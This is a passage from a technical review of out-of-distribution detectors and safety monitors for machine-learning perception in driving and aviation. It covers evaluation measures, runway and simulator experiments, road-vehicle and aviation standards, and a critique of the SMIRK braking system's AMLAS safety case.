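The rule set the recurrent network's threshold so high that the network almost never raised an alarm. AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so it does not show that the chosen one was nearly useless. An AUROC of 0.924 also does not mean that most alarms are right. In the unusual driving conditions, only 28% of the autoencoder's 1,432 alarms preceded a failure.

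### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that require engineers to specify the harm. The engineers define two scores for what happens after the main model has processed an input x. The safety return Rˢ is high if nobody comes to harm, and the mission return Rᴹ is high if the system does its job. Both add up rewards over the rest of the drive or flight. With f for the main model alone, (f, m) for the model with its monitor m, and Ω for a model that is always right, the averages over all inputs are

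$$\text{Safety Gain} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\bigr],$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{\Omega}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\bigr],$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\bigr].$$

Safety Gain is the harm the monitor prevents, and Residual Hazard is the harm that remains. Together they equal the harm the main model would cause without a monitor. Availability Cost is the useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

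In the simplest version, every accepted wrong output costs one unit of safety and every rejected correct output costs one unit of availability. If the main model is wrong on a share e of the inputs, the measures become

$$\text{SG} = e\,(1-\text{miss rate}), \qquad \text{RH} = e \cdot \text{miss rate}, \qquad \text{AC} = (1-e)\cdot\text{false alarm rate}.$$

This version treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 km/h limit is worse than mistaking a 30 km/h limit for a 20 km/h one.

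The choice can reverse the verdict on a monitor. In the driving simulator CARLA, they ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They disturbed the camera images with smoke, sun flare, missing pixels and other faults. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. They then evaluated the same simulations in two ways:

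| What counts as harm | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted error of the main model | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard as measured by model errors, with little drawback. When hazard was measured by collisions instead, the monitor removed half of it but also reduced driving by 80%. Driving was reduced so much because a single false alarm ended the drive. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of frames, the car would stop on average after about 15 of the simulation's 220 frames.

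Even the halved number of collisions is weak evidence. Without the monitor, about 15% of the simulations, or eight, included an accident, and the monitor prevented about four of them. If the eight were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of accidents that the monitor prevents is 16% to 84%. The simulation also let the car stop from one frame to the next, which no real car can do.

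A rejection can itself cause harm, as it did when SMIRK's detector cancelled braking for road workers. Guerin and colleagues measured this effect for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. The main model proposes landing zones, and the monitor checks them for roads and buildings. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute wherever it is. The monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe zones. The researchers also compared where the drone would have landed with and without the monitor. By that measure, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard, because it also rejected safe zones when there was no good alternative.

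*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also describes evaluations that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, which requires a simulator or a good model of the consequences. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a monitor based on fuzzy logic. Most experiments still count the main model's errors, so their results indicate how safe the system is only if each error is about equally harmful and the fallback is safe.

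### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the three measures for their landing system. Their images come from LARD, a public dataset of runways seen from approaching aircraft. They removed the training images outside the ODD and split the remaining 64% by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. Their main model is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector that they trained further on the runway images.

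The main test set contains 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway in each image. An image counts as an error if the model misses the runway or draws any false box. With the required overlap of 70%, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

Three monitors then checked each image in series: the position check (ODD), the appearance check (OoD) and the box-abstraction monitor (out-of-model-scope). The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published values.

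| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Safety Gain if the same share were rejected at random | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| OoD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OoD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 | 19.5% |
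| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| OoD and out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, Residual Hazard fell from 0.202 to 0.105, a Safety Gain of 0.097. The monitors stopped about 215 of 447 errors but also discarded about 688 correct outputs. In total they rejected 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that share at random would stop 40.8% of the errors, for a Safety Gain of 0.082. Only the remaining 0.015 comes from the monitors' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. The error rate among accepted outputs fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

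Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly beat random rejection. It rejected about 234 images, of which about 88 were errors, whereas the same number chosen at random would contain 47 errors on average, give or take about six. The OoD monitor stopped about 91 errors, compared with an expected 85, and chance could easily explain this difference. Adding it to the other two monitors did not lower the error rate among accepted outputs. These comparisons treat the images as independent, although there are about 28 of each runway, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

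Comparing monitors with random rejection would also be useful in other experiments. Guerin and colleagues also tested two deliberately simple monitors on small photographs with altered brightness. The one that used the main model's features had a Safety Gain of 0.074 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. The main model was wrong on 32.5% of the images, so rejecting as many images at random as the monitor did would also have given a Safety Gain of 0.074. The other monitor, which used a separate autoencoder, had a Safety Gain of 0.184, compared with 0.158 for random rejection.

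The comparison is less fair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system inside its ODD, not to predict errors. The Availability Cost still includes correct outputs on images outside the ODD. On the images that the ODD monitor accepted, the other two monitors together stop about 33% of the errors and reject about 24% of the correct outputs. Rejecting the same share of outputs at random would stop 26% of the errors. This result is somewhat better, but still a poor trade for an aircraft that needs its landing system.

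The experiment tests one small model with simple monitors, and better monitors may well remove more risk. Dario and colleagues chose the OoD monitor, for example, to illustrate the principle.

### Perfect scores from rejecting everything

Dario and colleagues also applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. On six of the 15 corrupted image sets, the OoD monitor left a Residual Hazard of 0.000. It rejected every image in five of these sets and 99.8% of the images in the sixth, which had mild noise. The share of images a monitor rejects is the sum of its Safety Gain and Availability Cost.

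| Corruption | Errors of the main model | Images rejected by the OoD monitor | Safety Gain | Safety Gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Noise, severe | 81.6% | 100% | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 81.0% | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 0.199 | 0.205 |
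| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.060 | 0.075 |

Rejecting every output is sensible under severe noise, when the model is wrong on four images in five, but under mild noise it discards two correct outputs for every error. Dario and colleagues consider such losses acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. That may be right for noise from a faulty camera, but light fog is not rare at many airports.

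On the nine image sets where the monitor still accepted more than 1% of images, it did slightly better than random rejection on three and worse on six. It can often detect that an image is corrupted, but it cannot predict which corrupted images the model will get wrong. This is expected, because the monitor has no information about the model.

The out-of-model-scope monitor has that information, yet under medium-severity noise the error rate among accepted outputs rose from 60% to 69%. The monitor rejected 18.3% of the images and gained 0.037, whereas random rejection would have gained 0.110. This is probably because the monitor has nothing to check when noise makes the model miss a runway, so it rejects images where the model still found something.

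### The risk-coverage curve

A single threshold yields one value for safety and one for availability. The risk-coverage curve plots the trade-off for all thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\bigl(s(x) \le \tau\bigr), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\bigl(f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \mid s(x) \le \tau\bigr),$$

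where s(x) is the detector's score and τ the threshold. The simple versions of the three measures give the same information for one threshold, because coverage is 1 − SG − AC and risk is RH divided by coverage. For a detector that rejects at random, the curve is a horizontal line. The three runway monitors together correspond to a single point, with a coverage of 59% and a risk of 17.7%, not far below the random line at 20.2%.

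A safety engineer can mark the highest tolerable risk on the curve and read off how much coverage is left. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) therefore recommends using the curve to connect a network's measured performance with safety requirements.

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tried this with segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The models were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one with a smaller network (MobileNet) at the front and one with a larger network (ResNet). All three were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities. The detector scored each pixel by the Mahalanobis distance between the model's output and the typical outputs for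 the predicted class.

As an example safety requirement, they assumed that risk must not exceed 15% and coverage must be at least 50%. They did not derive these limits from a hazard. The table lists the coverage each of the three models retained at 15% risk on six evaluation sets. None of the models was trained on any of these sets, including the KITTI images that other researchers use for training.

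| Evaluation set | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation images | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI, training images (Karlsruhe) | 95% | 62% | 98% |
| KITTI, validation images (Karlsruhe) | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | Below 0.1% | 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | Below 0.1% | 0.1% |

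Eight of the 18 combinations met both limits. All three models passed on Cityscapes and on the KITTI training images, and PSPNet and the larger DeepLab model also passed on the KITTI validation images. No model passed on A2D2 or BDD100K. The larger DeepLab model came close on A2D2, where it would have reached 50% coverage at a risk of 15.24%.

The detector reduced risk on unfamiliar roads. On the BDD100K images, rejecting half of the pixels lowered the larger DeepLab model's risk from about 43% to about 29%. This is a larger improvement than the runway monitors achieved, but the remaining risk is still far above the 15% limit.

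Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas, so a risk of 15% does not mean that 15% of the pixels are wrong. The overlap appears to be an average over 19 classes, so a few pixels of a rare class can change the result considerably. On the KITTI training images, for example, the larger DeepLab model's risk fell from 24% to 15% with less than 2% of the pixels rejected, which would be impossible if risk were the share of wrong pixels. Risk defined this way is also a poor measure of danger, because a wrongly labelled strip of pavement can count as much as a missed pedestrian.

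The coverage values are a best case because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image, spread between that image's smallest and largest distances, and averaged the results across images. They acknowledge that this is infeasible while driving. A car would need a threshold set in advance, which would probably reject too much of some images and too little of others.

Some of the poor performance on A2D2 and BDD100K may come from the datasets rather than the models. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so a correct prediction can count as wrong, and some BDD100K cameras do not face straight ahead. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a new country from the effects of a new camera or a different labelling guide.

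PSPNet performed best on Cityscapes but worse than the larger DeepLab model on every other set, so a team that compared models only on familiar images would have chosen the wrong one. Stricter rejection also sometimes increased PSPNet's risk, so engineers need to check the usual assumption that a stricter threshold is safer against the curve before relying on it.

### Predicting failures in simulated driving

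In a simulator, researchers can let the main model steer and observe whether the car leaves the road. This measures harm better than counting errors frame by frame, because a wrong steering angle may not matter if the next one corrects it. In an early study from 2019, Stocco and colleagues ran 72 simulations with three steering networks on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. Their detector, SelfOracle, had to raise an alarm at least four seconds before a failure.

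The best version of SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 4.6% in normal driving. The researchers counted alarms in windows of about three seconds, so this rate means up to 55 false alarms an hour. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, or about two an hour, but SelfOracle then predicted only 56% of the failures. The researchers warn that the injected bad weather built up gradually, which may have made failures easier to predict early than they would be on a real road.

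*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with newer methods on 265 simulated failures. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the steering network from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as the score. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times with some neurons randomly switched off. ThirdEye computes which parts of the image influence the steering and looks for unusual patterns. Each cell below gives the share of failures predicted, followed by the share of alarms that were correct.

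| Detector | One second before failure | Three seconds before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 84%, 89% |
| Deep ensemble, 10 networks | 100%, 81% | 88%, 77% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 100%, 81% | 84%, 71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98%, 39% | 83%, 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94%, 67% | 64%, 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93%, 25% | 82%, 24% |

Three seconds is the most important interval here because it was enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph in an earlier study with the same simulator. An ensemble of five networks took an average of 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. These averages do not establish a worst-case response time.

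The numbers for the ensembles are probably too favourable. Grewal and colleagues tried many configurations and five threshold settings, and reported results for the best ones on the same failures they had used to choose them. The recordings of normal driving consisted of only three simulations, far too few to demonstrate a low false alarm rate over hours of driving. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common failures are. If a detector raises one false alarm an hour and the car would fail once in 100 hours, fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct.

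One part of the comparison appears to favour detectors that use the model's internals. Some of the failures happened in sunny weather with a steering network that was faulty because researchers had deliberately introduced defects into its training. SelfOracle predicted 41% of these failures three seconds ahead, while the ensemble of ten networks predicted 87%. SelfOracle uses only the images, so it should struggle when the images are ordinary and the fault lies in the model.

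But the recordings came from an earlier study, and the ensembles were newly trained networks that drove reliably in normal conditions. The disagreement was apparently among these new networks, not the faulty ones that had left the road. They may have disagreed because the camera views became unusual as the car drifted towards the edge, which would also explain how SelfOracle predicted 41%.

Neither study connected the alarms to a fallback, so the car kept driving after each alarm. The results therefore show how many failures a perfect fallback could have avoided, but not any harm from unnecessary stops. In the CARLA braking experiment, where an alarm did stop the car, false alarms prevented most of the driving.

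*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses failure prediction before deployment instead. Its tool, Foresee, calculates where the vehicle could be in the next moments and picks out near misses in a simulation. It then varies the conditions around each near miss until the vehicle fails. In CARLA, it found 38% more failures than a search guided by an existing failure predictor, and more than twice as many as a random search. A false alarm here wastes only some computing time, and each failure Foresee finds can become a test case for a detector.

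## What do safety standards ask for, and has any detector supplied it?

The standards for road vehicles require developers to deal with inputs that a learned component cannot handle, but let them decide whether to use an OoD detector and how good it must be. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has a published safety case that includes a detector and follows a recognised assurance method, but the evidence for the detector is much weaker than the evidence for the main model. With the detector switched on, the system also breaks one of its own requirements as written.

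### Two standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Borg and colleagues summarise its process as a loop. Engineers specify the function and identify the risks. If a risk is unacceptable, they find the conditions that trigger it and change the function. Verification and validation follow, and during validation engineers must also estimate how likely the undiscovered hazardous scenarios are. They add any scenario they uncover to the known ones, and the loop starts again. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

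In this process, an OoD detector is a change to the function, made to reduce a risk. Engineers who add one have to repeat the process, because the detector can create new hazards, such as cancelling an emergency stop. Under the standard, each developer decides how to collect the evidence and how much is enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates its requirements in a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. Several of them bear on detectors:

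- Developers must define the input space, meaning both the operating conditions and the format of the data.
- If the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of that space, they must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system.
- They must identify safety requirements that support "the measures ensuring AI safety during operation".
- They must define measures that reduce the risk from AI errors, and argue that the measures are effective.

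A team could meet the last two with an OoD detector, a second sensor or a simple range check. A learned detector is presumably an AI component too, so the specification's other rules would also apply to it. It would need its own safety requirements, data requirements traced to them, and test cases with pass and fail criteria. These are probably the strongest requirements for a detector in either document, although they are only implied.

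ISO 21448 has been a full international standard since 2022, while a PAS (publicly available specification) is a preliminary document that ISO can issue with less agreement among its members. Manufacturers have to comply with either document only if a regulation or a customer's contract requires it.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The network must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 m, and place them within 1.2 m of their true position. Hawkins translates these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a combined measure of missed, false and badly placed detections. The network must meet this minimum in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

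The requirement on false detections shows how easily a requirement can be misworded. Where no stop sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this allows false detections in up to 99% of frames. The intended limit is evidently 1%, the figure a later paper gives for the same example.

The example's only check on inputs is in the image pre-processing, which "might also reject images" that are too dark or too noisy, or that show damage to the camera. A rejection could trigger a safe state in the vehicle. The example sets no limit on how many bad images the check may accept or how many good ones it may reject, and it reports no test of the check. The example is not presented as covering every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so the omission is weak evidence about the specification itself.

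Engineers could derive a detector requirement from one result in the example. The network keeps its precision above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that if fog can be thicker than that, the developers may have to negotiate a limit on the fog in which the system operates. The car must then recognise when fog exceeds that limit. A detector for this purpose would have a clear boundary, and testers could measure its miss rate on images just beyond it.

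The data could also supply out-of-distribution objects for a test. The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, and the developers removed images of signs that do not exist in the United Kingdom. The removed images would be a fairly hard test because they come from the same cameras and show signs that resemble the known ones.

### Aviation guidance

EASA comes closer to asking for an OoD detector in its guidance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) says a system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the applicant has shown adequate performance, and should tell its users about deviations. SMIRK has no display, so it would not meet the second expectation.

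A concept paper is not a regulation, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of compliance. These proposals have no legal force until EASA adopts them, and even then an applicant can usually propose another way to comply.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. Publication alone would not make it binding. As with DO-178C, its practical force depends on whether regulators recognise it as a means of compliance.

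### AMLAS: six stages and their evidence

The standards give little guidance on how to assemble the evidence for a learned component. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides much of what is missing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a revised account. AMLAS is voluntary, but it has influenced official guidance for defence and healthcare in Britain.

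Each stage produces documents, data sets or test results, which AMLAS calls artefacts and labels with letters. Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one has evidence attached. AMLAS supplies patterns for these diagrams, with blanks for project details. The last column below applies the stages to a learned OoD detector.

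| Stage | Main artefacts | What a detector would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements allocated to the component | The hazard it must control and the fallback after a rejection |
| 2. Requirements | Machine learning safety requirements and results of their validation | Limits on misses and false alarms |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data | Foreign inputs for setting the threshold, and different ones for testing |
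| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | Reasons for the choice of score, network and threshold |
| 5. Verification | Justification of the verification data; independent test results | A test on foreign and ordinary inputs that the developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Log of deployment assumptions; integration test plan and results | A test of the detector and its fallback in the complete system |

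Data connect the stages. Development data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Verification data need not be balanced, and Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect them with an "adversarial mindset", focusing on realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. For a detector, these would include unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones.

The sixth stage introduces runtime monitoring. Developers record which inputs they expect the model to receive and how the system will recognise use outside its safe scope. Paterson and colleagues note that this requires monitors aligned with the description of the operating environment. If a monitor finds a violation, the system must be able to recover, for instance by switching to another component.

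The argument for this stage includes a claim that violations of the assumptions will be "acceptably managed". The suggested evidence for monitoring is the log of assumptions, which can show that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct, but not that a monitor meets them. A team with a learned detector would therefore have to take the detector itself through all six stages to get evidence that it meets the requirements.

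AMLAS would need some adaptation for this, because it was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. SMIRK's autoencoder needs no labels, so it is unsupervised, and Paterson and colleagues leave unsupervised learning to later work.

The 2021 guidance also lets developers reduce the demands on a learned component if a part of the system that doesn't use machine learning provides redundancy. It doesn't mention a similar allowance for learned backups. This seems sensible, because a detector of unknown reliability can't justify a weaker main model.

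### From a hazard to SMIRK's detector

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK in a two-year project with several Swedish companies. They believe they were the first to apply the method completely without having developed it. Their safety case contains all 34 artefacts of the original version of AMLAS.

The derivation begins with a workshop that identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake with no pedestrian present, which the project calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The top-level requirement is therefore that the car must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

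The project split this sentence into two requirements. The "if" part requires the system to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and the "only if" part requires it to reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. The OoD detector exists to meet the second requirement, and the project regarded the detector and its accompanying rules as its main contribution.

Six performance requirements add numerical targets, and four robustness requirements prohibit recognition from depending on a pedestrian's pose, size or appearance. All ten apply to the recognition component as a whole, which includes both networks. None limits the detector's own miss rate or false alarm rate.

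Without the detector, SMIRK would have failed its requirement on false detections in both the internal and the independent test. The developers had set the main model's confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections at 0.1% of images. On new images, the main model alone produced false detections in 0.42% of images in the internal test and 0.21% in the independent one.

### Choosing the pixels, the distance and the threshold

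The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This version showed promise in recognising that the car had left its ODD, for example at nightfall or in heavy fog. But it could not reject a cone or a sphere, because these objects took up so little of the image that they hardly changed the reconstruction error.

They then tried three ways of cropping the image to the object that the main model had found. The best method stretched the contents of the main model's bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian, and the final detector receives only this crop. This made it better at rejecting shapes, but the crop contains little of the background that would help it recognise fog or darkness. None of the published tests covers those conditions. A second detector for the whole image could have kept the ability to recognise them.

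The detector was also unreliable at close range. Reconstruction errors for nearby pedestrians overlapped with those for cylinders, probably because few training images showed anything that close. After comparing four options, the developers decided to use the detector only for objects at least 10 m away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers the last 10 m in about half a second.

The threshold of 0.004 came from the validation images, in which the only outliers were cylinders. Cylinders make up 0.23% of the development data. If the same share applies to the 27,843 validation images, about 64 of those images contained cylinders, and they came from a few simulated crossings.

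The rejected images may not all be outliers, even if there are as many of them as there are outliers. A detector that rejected 40 cylinders and 24 pedestrians would satisfy this rule as well as one that rejected all 64 cylinders. The paper does not report how many cylinders or how many pedestrians the detector rejected at this threshold.

It is also unclear whether the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct cylinders. The developers trained it on the training part of the development data, which included cylinders, and they don't say whether they removed them first. If they didn't, the threshold may separate pedestrians from a shape that the detector had been trained on.

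### What the tests found

The simulator provides eight human figures and five shapes, and the project used each in only one data set. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the independent verification. The results below cover all distances.

| | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Woman in business dress, child, male road worker |
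| Shapes | Spheres and cones | Cubes and pyramids |
| False detections, main model alone | 711 | 990 |
| False detections with the OoD detector | 20 | 533 |
| Missed pedestrians, main model alone | 191 | 4,255 |
| Missed pedestrians with the OoD detector | 212 | 7,017 |

In the internal test, the detector discarded 21 of 134,948 correct detections, a false alarm rate of about 0.016%. In the independent test, it discarded 2,762 of 198,457, or 1.4%, mostly images of the road worker. The developers could not have discovered this from their own test data, so reserving some figures for independent testers was worthwhile.

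All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 m of the car, a distance it covers in 2.6 seconds at top speed. The detector rejected no correct detections at longer range. The misses therefore occurred where the driver has the least time to notice that the car is not braking.

On a different data set, the detector's benefits were smaller than the drop in false detections suggests. By subtraction, 456 of the 990 false detections in the independent test were shapes, and the detector rejected all 456. Another 533 were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, mostly children more than 80 m away, for whom braking would be right. The detector also rejected about six correct pedestrian detections for every shape. This ratio depends on the data, which contained far more pedestrians than shapes.

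The sample of shapes was also small. Borg and colleagues report that the false detections were pyramids and children, so the main model apparently never mistook a cube for a pedestrian. The detector runs only after the main model reports a pedestrian, so its independent test on foreign objects included only pyramids. Even if all 20 simulated pyramid crossings reached the detector and were statistically independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the detector fails in fewer than 14% of such crossings.

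### A requirement with two limits

The project checked four of the performance requirements on the verification images with and without the detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Main model alone | With the OoD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
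| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it meets the one in the last row only under a looser limit. Under the original requirement, in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian may be missed in more than 20% of the frames (one in five). At most 1% of sequences may therefore contain two or more misses. In reporting the test results, Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% instead and give no reason for the change.

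The main model comfortably meets the written limit of 1% by itself but exceeds it once the detector is added. Without the detector, the main model fails the limit on false detections, so no tested configuration meets all four requirements as written. The 1% may be a mistake, since 3% appears consistently in both sets of results, but a safety case has to establish which figure is the requirement.

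The second row shows another problem with limits on the combined system. The detector raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m about 18-fold, but the system still passed because the 7% limit was so generous. A separate limit on the detector's false alarms would have exposed this increase.

### Driving tests

The project also tested the complete system in simulated drives. In the 25 drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian was only 15 to 20 m away at the start, and the car could not stop in time. In 13 further drives, the car never braked for a shape. The system also passed all 38 drives when the testers randomly varied the drives' numerical values by up to 10%. The longest computing time was 51.6 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds available per image.

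Four of the 25 test drives featured the road worker, and none of the four failed. This isn't surprising, because the detector rejects fewer than 4% of his images. With only four successes, the true failure rate for such drives could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

The 25 drives cannot cover every pair of test conditions, although Borg and colleagues state that they do. Six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs, and each drive can cover only one of them. For example, the road worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it.

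The drives with shapes have a similar gap. The test plan lists stationary objects and objects that start on the road, but all 13 drives use a shape moving in from the side. So SMIRK was not tested on an object lying still in its lane, which is probably the most common kind of obstacle on a country road.

### Did the detector receive the same scrutiny?

The safety case treats the two networks very differently.

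| Evidence | Pedestrian detector | OoD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety requirement | Refined into numerical limits | One sentence without a number |
| Data requirements linked to it | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Simulated scenarios | 4,928 with pedestrians | 100 with shapes |
| Development record | An official AMLAS artefact | A separate description, outside that artefact |
| Basis of the threshold | A limit on false detections | The number of outliers in the validation images |
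| Results of its own | Yes | Only together with the pedestrian detector |

The data requirements include one for "both positive and negative examples". This requirement matters more to the OoD detector than almost any other, but the table linking data requirements to safety requirements omits it.

The difference is clearest in the argument. The claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians is divided into claims about performance and robustness, which are supported by test results. For the claim that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar input, the evidence is instead the "safety cage architecture", the project's name for the detector and its rules. This shows that SMIRK's design includes a detector, but not that the detector works. The project had test results with shapes that would have been better evidence.

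The argument for deployment relies on the same architecture to support both the claim that the system monitors erroneous inputs sufficiently and the claim that it responds acceptably. The response is to leave the driver in control, which is reasonable when the rejected object is a pyramid, but when it is a road worker, the detector has rejected a correct detection and created the other hazard. The argument contains no claim about how often that may happen.

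AMLAS provides a place for developers to record such a weakness. SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour includes hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's failure at close range, but not the road worker.

The case still has considerable strengths. Reviewers from all the partner organisations took part in formal inspections of the project's requirements and data specifications. The project also published its code, images and test reports, and outsiders can find these gaps only because that material is detailed enough to check.

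### Simulated negative examples and other lessons

The most important lesson for OoD detection concerns negative examples, which are images of things that are not pedestrians. Real recordings naturally include them, for example animals, litter, road signs and shadows. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody has scripted it, and that the scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds. They consider how to specify negative examples for synthetic data an open question.

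Using simulation affects the detector more than the main model. A simulated pedestrian at least resembles a real one, but a plain pyramid crossing the road at 4 m/s resembles nothing a driver will meet. Simulation also prevented the project from fully carrying out the last step of ISO 21448, because a search for unknown hazards can find little in a world where the developers placed every object.

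The usual terms for errors also confused the team. A box that covers too little of a real pedestrian counts as a false positive, although braking for that pedestrian would be correct. The project therefore used "ghost braking" for the system's errors and "false positive" only for the model's. Without this distinction, a reader could easily credit the OoD detector with preventing hundreds of dangerous stops that would never have happened.

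The simulator also simplified the radar. All pedestrians had the same signature, and all shapes shared a basic spherical one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests.

The companies were very reluctant to have their names attached to anything that could imply liability, so the project largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. This does little harm in a demonstrator, but an assessor of a real car would need to know who set the detector's threshold and who approved it.

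### What an assessor would still ask for

Before accepting SMIRK's detector in a real vehicle, an assessor would probably want at least the following:

- A limit on the share of foreign objects that the detector may accept, and another on the share of correctly detected pedestrians that it may reject, both derived from the two hazards.
- A decision on whether 1% or 3% of five-frame sequences may contain repeated misses, with the reason.
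- An explanation of why the detector rejects the road worker, followed by a test on many other people in unusual clothing.
- The detector's results at several thresholds, since nobody can judge from a single value whether 0.003 or 0.005 would have been safer.
- Tests with objects that could plausibly cause ghost braking. The project's own description of the hazard names animals and traffic cones.
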